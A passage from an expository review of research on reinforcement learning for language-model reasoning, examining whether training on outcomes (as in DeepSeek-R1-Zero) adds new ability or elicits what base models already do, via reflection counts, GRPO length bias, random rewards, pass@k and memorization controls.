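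Xie and colleagues found that scores differed even between two spellings of the same word. Responses containing "re-evaluate" scored well above average, while those containing "reevaluate" scored below average. The unhyphenated form was rare, and they suggest that the model does better with forms that were common in its base training. Responses containing "recheck" also scored lower, perhaps because the model writes it when its reasoning is already going wrong.

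Counting reflective words can underestimate how much a model checks its work. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Early in training, one model commented on its attempts, writing for example that 8 × 35 is 280, "which is too high". Later it dropped the comments and tried one combination after another until it hit the target. A count of reflective words would have fallen, though the model was still checking its results.

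It is also unclear how much visible reflection helps. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight tries, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. The comparison can't establish whether reflection is useful, because a model may reflect most when an attempt is going badly. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that reflection might still help the model explore during training. But the result means that a simultaneous rise in reflection and scores is weak evidence that one caused the other.

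### Reflection in the base model

Several groups had noticed early on that the small base models in open imitations of R1-Zero already reflected before any reinforcement learning. None of them had tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model DeepSeek used, so Liu and colleagues ran it on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's template. They found "a decent amount" of self-reflection. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, the model inserted an "awkward silence", wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking", and tried again. In another, about a sum of sines, it wrote "Aha! I can use this".

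R1-Zero's base model therefore already showed reflection before training. Training made reflection more frequent, and Liu and colleagues found that the trained model correctly answered most of the questions the base model had got wrong.

The base model's habits came from its training text, and DeepSeek acknowledges that answers by OpenAI's models in that text may have passed on some of those models' knowledge. DeepSeek also says the base model can generate plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning can "identify and optimize" the good ones. This describes selection, which is a more modest claim than the main text's statement that the model "autonomously develops" its strategies. We can't tell how much of R1-Zero's reflection came from people and how much from earlier AI without tracing it through 14.8 trillion tokens.

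Comparing a trained model with the wrong starting model can hide all of this. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared four "aha" models with four "no-aha" models of the same size and found that the aha models more often began sentences with words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Okay". But the aha models were small models that DeepSeek had trained to copy R1's outputs, without reinforcement learning, and the no-aha models were ordinary chat models. The differences are therefore evidence about R1's style, which DeepSeek had partly shaped with edited examples, but not about whether outcome rewards produced that style.

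### Adding the behaviour before training

Finding reflection in a base model doesn't prove that training depends on it. Gandhi and colleagues tested whether it does by giving two 3-billion-parameter base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both began with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60%, while Llama reached about 30%.

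Gandhi and colleagues then looked for four behaviours in the models' text:

- **Verification** means checking a result.
- **Backtracking** means giving up an approach that isn't working.
- **Subgoal setting** means breaking the problem into steps.
- **Backward chaining** means working back from the target.

Before training, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama did, and more often than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, in which backtracking was still rare.

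To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, the researchers "primed" the models by first training them briefly on worked Countdown examples that showed chosen behaviours. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the examples. After priming with examples that included backtracking, Llama improved during reinforcement learning at least as much as Qwen.

Two controls make this result persuasive. To test whether extra text alone helped, by giving the model more computation before it answers, Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with empty reasoning and, separately, with as many meaningless placeholder tokens as the real examples contained. Llama stayed at about 30–35% in both cases. To test whether the model was learning from the correct answers in the examples, they also primed it with examples that showed the right behaviours but ended in wrong answers. Llama did just as well with these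 as with the correct examples.

The reinforcement learning still had an effect of its own. When the priming examples included all four behaviours, training strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two. When the examples paired backtracking with only one of those other two, that behaviour survived. Training on outcomes therefore strengthened the behaviours that were useful for this puzzle, among those the starting model already showed. Gandhi and colleagues write that reinforcement learning "can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful trajectories".

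Examples written for Countdown could have taught the model something specific to Countdown. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues sorted mathematical web pages by whether they contained the four behaviours, which were infrequent even there, and used a model to rewrite both groups as questions, thoughts and answers. They then trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other before reinforcement learning. Llama matched Qwen after training on the pages with the behaviours, but improved little after training on the pages without them.

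This is the best evidence that the starting model's habits help determine what training can achieve, because the researchers changed those habits while keeping the amount and format of the text the same. But it covers only small models, short runs and one kind of puzzle, and Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks to favour other behaviours. A much larger model might also produce a rare behaviour by chance during millions of attempts, which a 3-billion-parameter model trained for 250 steps has little opportunity to do.

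Liu and colleagues got a compatible result in mathematics. They applied the same reinforcement learning to three versions of Llama-3.2-3B and averaged the scores on five mathematics tests. The original model rose from 3.3% to 6.8%. A version with extra base training on mathematical web text rose from 6.0% to 14.8%, and one also trained on questions joined to their answers rose from 0.1% to 20.7%. The version with the lowest score before reinforcement learning had the highest one after it, so a low starting score doesn't mean the ability is missing.

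### The prompt and the starting score

A clumsy prompt can make a base model look far less capable than it is. Liu and colleagues measured this on Qwen2.5-Math, two base models that many groups had used to reproduce R1-Zero's results. The scores are averages over the same five tests.

| Prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7% | 23.8% |
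| Qwen's own template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| The question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

After reinforcement learning on suitable questions, the smaller model reached about 40% whether it trained with R1-Zero's template, Qwen's template or none. This is 32 points above its score before training with R1-Zero's template, and 7 points above its score before training with the question alone. Liu and colleagues say that the template destroys an ability which training then rebuilds. Some of an apparent gain may also come from practice in presenting the answer, which *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines.

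Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers included questions joined to their answers in the base training, which would explain why these models answer so readily without a template. DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely of all the models tested to answer a bare question, and they call it "a nearly pure base model". A template therefore helped it, and R1-Zero's starting score of 15.6% on AIME is probably a fairer baseline than the Qwen figures above, although a better prompt might have raised that score.

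### How an algorithm can lengthen wrong answers

Readers of DeepSeek's paper commonly took longer responses as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues found a different cause in how software often implements GRPO. The training software adjusts the probability of each token separately, then combines the adjustments for a whole attempt, commonly by averaging them. Averaging divides the attempt's contribution to the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) by its number of tokens.

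In the earlier example, 4 of 16 attempts are correct and each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.58. Each token gets a push of −0.58 / 500 in a wrong attempt of 500 tokens, but only −0.58 / 5,000, a tenth as much, in one of 5,000 tokens. Training therefore discourages the tokens of the long attempt far less, so the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct answers, each token in a short one gets a bigger boost, which favours shorter answers.

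Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues' correction, divides every attempt by the same constant, such as the maximum length. It also does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example become +0.75 and −0.25. The table uses a constant of 5,000.

| Attempt | GRPO, push per token (× 0.00001) | Dr. GRPO, push per token (× 0.00001) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −116 | −5 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −12 | −5 |
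| Correct, 500 tokens | +346 | +15 |
| Correct, 5,000 tokens | +35 | +15 |

Only the comparison within each column matters, since a larger step size can make up for smaller numbers.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each algorithm. With both, responses grew longer as the reward rose, but only GRPO kept lengthening them after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on the test questions were much shorter, and its accuracy was about the same. The correction therefore removed only part of the growth in length, and that part had not been improving accuracy.

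Liu and colleagues found the same problem in all five of the popular open-source programs they checked for PPO, the older algorithm. Each program divided by response length, although PPO's formula contains no such step. They guess that programmers copied the step from base training, where it is harmless because every block of text has the same length.

It is uncertain whether this bias affected R1-Zero. The GRPO formula in the Nature paper does not divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both print a version that does. A published formula also doesn't always match the software. R1-Zero's correct and wrong answers both grew about eightfold in length, even though the bias favours short correct answers. The model can't predict with certainty which of its attempts will fail, so a tendency to write long answers could spread from wrong answers to right ones. Even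 so, the bias is unlikely to fully explain the longer answers.

Results from the uncorrected algorithm may still hold. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct attempts with training on only wrong ones. The length bias could easily have distorted this comparison, but repeating it with the corrected algorithm produced the same performance trends.

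### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) tested whether outcome training depends on the reward identifying correct answers, by using rewards that ignored correctness. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a 500-question test, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. On these figures, basing the reward on correctness added 7.7 points to the gain from random rewards.

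Llama and OLMo2, an open model family, improved little or got worse under random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. A researcher who tested only Qwen2.5-Math, and only on MATH-500, could have concluded that almost any reward taught it to reason.

Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards affect training because of GRPO's clipping. If a coin toss decides each score, every attempt has an average advantage of zero, so without clipping the upward and downward pushes should cancel out over time. Suppose that ε is 0.2, so that upward pushes stop counting once a token's probability reaches 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never blocks an upward push. A token with a probability of 0.05 reaches the bound at 0.06, and beyond that only downward pushes count. Random scores therefore tend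 to reinforce whatever the model was already likely to write. For Qwen2.5-Math, on this account, that is reasoning in the style of computer code, and more of it raises the model's test score.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to memorization. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) they gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem in 54.6% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8%. A model can't work out the rest of a problem's text by reasoning, so Qwen had very probably seen many of these problems in training. On a test whose problems were not in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Both accounts may be true, since pushing a model towards what it already tends to write could also bring out memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also connects the effect to "memorization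 shortcuts".

Other researchers doubt that either account is sufficient. *Checking the Checkers* cites work that found that the clipping effect is too small to carry a learning signal, and that random rewards can also help models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, meaning how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Its researchers believe that their training questions do not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's, because none of the datasets appear among the model's listed sources. But a model trained on new questions may still have memorized the test, and the paper notes that Qwen's developers acknowledged possible contamination between the training and test parts of MATH.

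*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examines the role of the starting model and the prompt. In one experiment, two versions of OLMo-2 trained on identical responses with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. Another experiment used strings of random tokens as questions, and putting an instruction to solve a math problem before them sharply changed the outcome after 500 steps. The same pattern appeared with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's proposed explanation is that the instruction draws out useful behaviour the model already has, and that some of the random updates happen to reinforce it.

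The question is open, as *Checking the Checkers* says, because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. But they agree on two points that matter for judging any claim of self-evolution: a model with strong existing tendencies can improve under a reward that carries no information, and a test released before the model can make any reward look useful.

There is fairly good evidence that R1-Zero's results don't come from memorization. DeepSeek's filter for overlap with test questions removed about six million mathematical texts, and DeepSeek-V3-Base's training text ended in July 2024. By DeepSeek's account, the 2024 Chinese olympiad took place after that date, and R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, while the chat model DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.2%. R1-Zero therefore can't have memorized those questions from its base training. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from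 rewarding correct answers, and DeepSeek reports no run with random rewards for comparison.

### The controls a study now needs

Anyone who claims that outcome training produced a reasoning behaviour should be able to answer each rival explanation in the table. The last column uses R1-Zero as its example because so many claims are based on it.

| Rival explanation | Control | What exists for R1-Zero |
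|---|---|---|
| A setting changed during the run | Keep settings fixed, or continue a copy of the run without the change | Length limit doubled at step 8,200; no parallel run reported |
| Longer text contains more of every word | Report reflection per thousand tokens and check samples by reading them | Raw counts of ten words |
| The base model already did it | Apply the same measure to the base model, with the same questions | Liu and colleagues found reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base |
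| The starting prompt was poor | Try several prompts and measure gains from the best one | Starting score from the training template |
| The algorithm favours long wrong answers | Repeat the training without dividing by response length | No division in the printed formula; software unknown |
| Any reward would have worked | Train with random rewards and otherwise identical settings | None reported |
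| The model had memorized the test | Use questions written after its training text ended | 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese olympiad |
| The behaviour makes no difference to the results | Add or remove it before training, with placeholder text of equal length as a control | Tested only on other, much smaller models |

Researchers should also repeat their main result on at least two model families, because Qwen2.5-Math has turned out to be unusual.

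Several of these controls need no training. DeepSeek could count reflective words per thousand tokens in responses it has generated, and it has released the base model, so anyone with enough hardware can test it under other prompts. A second run with random rewards would take about as many chip-hours as the original, 101,000, which helps explain why such experiments use small models. Testing the length limit would take less computation. If DeepSeek kept a copy of the model from step 8,200, it could repeat the last 2,200 steps, about a fifth of the run, under the old limit and see whether the use of "wait" still spikes.

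## Measuring whether training adds ability the base model lacked

A model's test score can rise because training added a new ability or because it elicited an existing one, making the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, may have been unable to solve the additional problems at all, or it may have already solved them on, for example, one attempt in ten. Researchers try to distinguish these cases by giving the base model many more attempts and checking whether it catches up.

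### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model's pass@k on a test is the average of this value over the problems.

In practice nobody knows p and has to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, worked out the standard way to do this. The tester generates n attempts at each problem, where n is at least k, counts the c correct ones, and calculates

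pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. If fewer than k attempts failed, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1. *CodeGen* (2022), a paper on an early code-writing model, used this formula with 200 attempts per task and k up to 100.

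Putting the observed success rate, c/n, into the first formula is simpler, but the result is too low on average. Suppose p is 50% and the tester makes two attempts to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 75%. A quarter of the time both attempts fail and the simple method gives 0%. Half the time one succeeds and it gives 75%, and a quarter of the time both succeed and it gives 100%. The average is 62.5%. The formula from Chen and colleagues gives 0%, 100% and 100% in the same cases, which averages to the correct 75%.

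To see why k matters, suppose a base model attempts 100 problems. It solves each of 50 problems on 40% of its attempts and each of the other 50 on 2%. After training, it solves each of 50 problems on 95% of its attempts and each of 10 others on 30%, but never solves the remaining 40.

| Attempts (k) | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% | 50.5% |
| 4 | 47.4% | 57.6% |
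| 16 | 63.8% | 60.0% |
| 64 | 86.3% | 60.0% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 60.0% |

Training has more than doubled the pass@1 score, yet the base model scores higher from 12 attempts onward because it can occasionally solve the 40 problems that the trained model no longer solves. It would be evidence of new ability if the trained model stayed ahead even with many attempts, by solving problems that the base model almost never solves.

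### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a pattern in real models like the one in the table. They compared Qwen and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions given R1-Zero-style training on school mathematics. They also tested models trained on programming and on problems with images, which started from versions already tuned to follow instructions.

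The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models passed them on every benchmark as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics and science test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. Two trained models known for strong AIME results started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but also fell behind as k grew. Yue and colleagues then tracked their own training run and found that pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

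They gave the base models no worked examples and used the same prompt as in training. A training template can hide much of what a base model can do, so this choice probably understated the base models' ability and can't explain their lead at large k.

The problems themselves also overlapped. On AIME 2024, nearly every problem that the trained model solved was one that its base model also solved within the allowed attempts. To check whether the base model could have written the same solutions, Yue and colleagues measured their perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

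PPL = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log P(yₜ | question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

Here yₜ is the t-th token of a response and T is the number of tokens. The trained model's responses were about as predictable to the base model as the more typical of the base model's own responses. Yue and colleagues take this to mean that the trained model's reasoning was already among the base model's likely outputs.

The perplexity evidence is weak, partly because it comes from only two AIME problems. Perplexity is also an average, so it can hide a few improbable choices that a solution depends on. If a model gives every token in a response a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If it instead gives 4% of them a probability of 0.05, the perplexity rises only to 1.25.

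By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the written solutions of R1, a stronger model, stayed clearly above its base model across the whole range of k. The test can therefore detect a gain, which strengthens the evidence that outcome training didn't produce one.

Yue and colleagues looked for simple remedies, but six training algorithms gave similar results. Increasing the number of attempts per question from 8 to 32 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still won at large k. They also suspected that the trained model's answers had become too alike, but making its sampling more random helped only a little and didn't close the gap. They conclude that current methods leave a model's reasoning ability limited by its base model, though they think longer training, better exploration or work over many turns might change this.

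### Questions with no correct attempt

The training method may explain this limit. When every attempt at a question fails, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the questions it most needs to improve on. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call these questions a "dead zone" for training in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

The argument is correct for a single group of attempts, but it doesn't prove that a question will stay unsolved. An unlikely success is still possible, and Cai and colleagues provide the calculation. If a model fails K times in a row, then with 95% confidence its chance of success per attempt is at most

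1 − 0.05^(1/K)

If a base model fails a question 256 times, the 95% upper confidence limit on its chance of success per attempt is about 1.2%. The true chance may therefore still be 1%, in which case about one in seven groups of 16 attempts would contain a correct solution for GRPO to reinforce.

Even with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt, a large training run can produce correct solutions to learn from. If 10,000 questions were this hard, one pass through them with 16 attempts each would produce about 160 correct solutions. The argument is strong only when success is far rarer. If every question had a one-in-a-billion chance of success on each attempt, the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training run would almost certainly have included no correct solution.

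Skills can also carry over from one question to another. Training on an easier question changes parameters that the model uses for all questions, so the model can become more likely to solve a harder one it has never solved. Once it does, the harder question also provides a training signal. But carry-over can also do harm. Yue and colleagues found that the number of problems with no successful attempts rose after training, which suggests that reinforcing a favoured approach to some problems can make the model less likely to use the approach that others need.

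Whether training can get past the base model's limit therefore has to be tested by experiment. The answer depends on how rare the successes are, how long the training run lasts and how much the questions have in common.

### Lucky guesses

One objection to Yue and colleagues' findings is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random each time would have about a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts, and about a 64% chance in 1,024. A base model that tries many different answers might therefore catch up with the trained model without reasoning correctly.

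*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. The paper concludes that training promotes correct reasoning even when only the final answer is rewarded. This is plausible, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning and so tends to earn more reward.

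But guessing can't explain everything that Yue and colleagues found. To check for it, they read the successful solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, the base model had at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of the 25 such problems it answered, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The curves also crossed in programming, where a program has to pass every test and a guess almost never does.

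The hand counts are small, and a human reader can miss an error. CoT-Pass@K has a similar weakness at scale because a person or a program has to judge every chain of thought. Lucky guesses probably account for part of the base models' rise on mathematics tests, but they don't affect the programming results.

### Longer training

Another reply is that most experiments stop too soon. *ProRL* (May 2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, is the best-known source for this view. As Cai and colleagues summarize it, longer and carefully controlled training can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

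*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a technical report by the chip company NVIDIA, describes a long reinforcement learning run that started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained to imitate R1. NVIDIA trained this model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on some 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

Long runs tend to fail because the model settles on a narrow set of responses, and its attempts become too similar for GRPO to learn from the differences. To prevent this, NVIDIA sampled responses more randomly and allowed larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. Like DeepSeek, it also kept a small penalty for drifting from a reference model and periodically updated the reference.

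The average gains in pass@1 were 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% in science and 54.8% on logic puzzles. But a gain in pass@1 can come entirely from elicitation, as in the invented example above, so these figures don't rebut the argument of Yue and colleagues. The starting model had also learned to imitate R1, a much stronger model, so some of the ability could have come from R1. And NVIDIA used validation questions from some of the tests it later reported, including AIME 2024, to guide its decisions during training, which may have inflated those scores.

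NVIDIA also had to supervise the run constantly, training in eight stages and restarting when validation scores fell or stopped improving. Between stages, the engineers added a new kind of task, began penalizing responses that never ended, changed the number of attempts per question and doubled the maximum response length. *Scaling Up RL* is good evidence that a small model can keep improving for much longer than most experiments run, but people had to intervene repeatedly to sustain the improvement.

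### Tasks that the base model had barely seen

With ordinary models, nobody knows exactly which skills the training text contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems. Each problem describes linked quantities, such as the numbers of different animals in several zoos, and asks for one of those quantities. The number of arithmetic operations needed to find it sets the difficulty.

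The models had 100 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied GRPO, using 200,000 samples from a chosen range of difficulty. They accepted a solution only if every step and the final answer matched the correct solution, so a right answer reached through wrong steps did not count.

| Operations in the test problem | Base model within 128 attempts | Effect of training on problems with 11–14 operations |
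|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Solved nearly all | Pass@1 rose, pass@128 did not |
| 11–14 | Solved some | Pass@128 rose |
| 15–20 | Solved almost none | Pass@128 rose |

The last row shows skills carrying over to harder problems. The base model almost never solved problems with 15 to 20 operations, and reinforcement learning did not include them, but training on somewhat easier problems made them solvable. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%.

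Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that training adds ability under two conditions. The base training must have covered the task only thinly, leaving something to learn, and the practice questions must be at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. They argue that this resolves the dispute, because Yue and colleagues used standard mathematics and programming tests, which resemble much of the text on the web.

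If the base model already solves nearly every problem within 128 attempts, reinforcement learning can hardly raise its pass@128. Heavy coverage in the base training could therefore explain why Yue and colleagues found no improvement, but not why the trained models dropped below their base models.

The artificial setting also let the researchers measure how much prior knowledge a model needs before outcome-based reinforcement learning can extend a skill. They varied how often the base model saw simple two-operation problems set in a rare context, such as a school rather than a zoo, and then trained every version on harder problems in both contexts. When the rare context made up 0% or 0.1% of the base training data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill to it. With 1%, the model learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations in that context.

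Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found something similar with a model that learned to rewrite strings of symbols using simple rules. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved problems that the base model had rarely solved even with far more attempts. The outcome depended on whether the base training had organized the rules into procedures that reinforcement learning could shorten. A simpler method, which trained the model only on its own successful attempts, improved results at first, but the gains then levelled off.

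They repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on the simplification of logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model could reach valid short solutions that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024 attempts. It had learned "macros", single steps that replace several, and could apply them to new variables and to a kind of problem that had never required them in training. This is stronger evidence than the results from the 100-million-parameter models, because Qwen3-4B had the usual broad base training. But the task is still narrow and has precise rules.

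The models in these experiments already knew the individual steps, and only the combination was new. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so a sceptic can always say that the base model would have found the solution eventually. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct proof after an astronomical number of attempts, so they only consider numbers that someone could really run, such as 128 or 1,024. By that practical standard, both controlled studies found an ability that the starting model lacked.

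### A curriculum with some teaching

In June 2026, Cai and colleagues tried to produce such a gain on ordinary mathematics, using five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and about 1,900 training questions. In each of three rounds, the model first attempted every question up to 256 times, to find the ones it could barely solve and the ones it couldn't solve at all. A stronger model then wrote detailed solutions to between 20 and 43 questions near that boundary, and the smaller model trained on them. Finally, the smaller model trained with GRPO on questions chosen to be hard but not hopeless.

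Pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than before training, averaged over the models and three tests. With ordinary outcome training, it fell by 0.5 points on average, but the change differed greatly between models.

| Starting model | Ordinary training: change in pass@256 on AIME 2024 / AIME 2025 / MATH-500 | Curriculum: change on the same tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.3 / +24.4 / +4.7 | +26.7 / +21.1 / +3.1 |
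| Qwen2.5-7B | −13.3 / 0.0 / −1.7 | +12.2 / +18.9 / +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −16.7 / −10.0 / −18.2 | +6.7 / 0.0 / +14.4 |

Ordinary training raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on all three tests, and it beat the curriculum on two of them. The claim that outcome training never raises pass@k at large k is therefore too strong, even for standard mathematics tests. The Llama result was what Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

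The curriculum's success is harder to interpret because Cai and colleagues compare it with the base model and with ordinary training, but not with a model that received only the teacher's solutions. Copying from a stronger model can raise pass@k on its own, so some of the gain may have come from the teacher. The teacher wrote very few solutions, so the model probably did not just memorize new mathematics from them. It could still have learned a more useful way of working, because the teacher's instructions included checking the work halfway through and considering an alternative method.

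Some of the scores also look odd. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had already learned from a strong reasoning model. Yet before further training it solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts, while plain Qwen2.5-7B solved 40%. A restriction in the test, perhaps on response length, may have lowered the DeepSeek model's score because it writes longer reasoning. If so, some of the apparent gain could come from learning to work within that restriction. The pass@1 figures are also unreliable. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 after the curriculum, one table gives 63.9%, while another gives 46.1% and lists 63.9% as pass@2.

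In this method, people decide how to find the boundary, and a stronger model helps the weaker model get past it. In some later methods, the model instead writes its own questions at the right difficulty.

### Format, openings and a few decisive words

Two studies from autumn 2026 look more closely at what training changed. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into "features", each of which tends to respond to a recognizable kind of text. They tracked the same features across every saved version of the model to see which grew stronger or weaker during training.

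In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the features that strengthened most were those that respond to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. The researchers then scored the model's answers twice, once requiring the prescribed format and once accepting any format.

| Version of the model | Correct and in the right format | Correct in any format | Used the right format |
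|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After 600 steps | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before training, with the growing features strengthened artificially | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

The score that training rewarded more than tripled, but most of that increase came from the model putting its answer where the verifier could find it. The share of correct answers rose from 27.5% to 30.8%, which is well within the margin of error. Strengthening the features in the untrained model had about the same effect as the training.

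When Du and colleagues trained the model for another 2,000 steps, correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and nearly all were now in the right format. They describe this as a modest improvement in reasoning itself. They also found a group of features that the model seems to need for arithmetic. Suppressing these features lowered the trained model's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%. But strengthening them in the untrained model recovered only a small part of the gain from training, so training on outcomes did more than strengthen these features.

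With another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Du and colleagues picked out 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, and that the trained model got right. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. This is clear evidence of elicitation, but only on problems that the base model already solved on nearly one attempt in four (its pass@1 was 23.5%). The result leaves open what would happen with problems it solved once in a thousand attempts.

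A comparison with prompting supports the same conclusion. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, while training raised it to 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%. Prompting therefore achieved nearly all of the gain from training on the easier problems, but only about a third of it on the harder ones.

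Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to locate where in the text the gain arises. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Then they had the base and trained models write a single response together. At each token, they compared the two models' most probable choices. They used the trained model's choice where these differed and let the base model write the token everywhere else.

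The base and trained models differed at only about 4% of tokens. Using the trained model's tokens at those positions raised the base model's pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training. Each substituted token also affects everything the base model writes after it, and the responses became nearly twice as long.

The trained model began its responses with "Alright". Making the base model begin with this word, with no other help, raised its score to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain. The later borrowed tokens mattered more but had no obvious pattern. In a sample of successful responses, about three quarters of these tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and around 2% were words that open a response or mark a pause.

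Training does more than teach a model to say "Wait" more often. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used fixed rules to insert "Wait" into the base model's text at places typical of the trained model, and the base model's score fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. The word is useful only where there is something to reconsider, and the rules couldn't identify those places.

They also tested whether training only "sharpens" the base model, making its likely responses more likely. Sharpening can be done without training by raising the probability of each whole response to a power, in this case the fourth. If one response was twice as probable as another, it becomes sixteen times as probable. On MATH-500, this recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from training for three models. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain. The sampling procedure also produced more repetition and more unfinished answers, which may explain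 some of its poor performance. Even so, the result counts against the simplest version of the elicitation view, in which training only reinforces what was already most probable. Training also changes particular decisions according to whether they lead to correct answers.

At 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which repeats the result of Yue and colleagues. The combination of the two models solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model alone, but the combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues therefore don't claim that training created solutions the base model could not have found. But the trained model's choices were evidently more useful than its pass@256 suggests, once they were separated from its narrower range of responses.

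### Small models and unpublished base models

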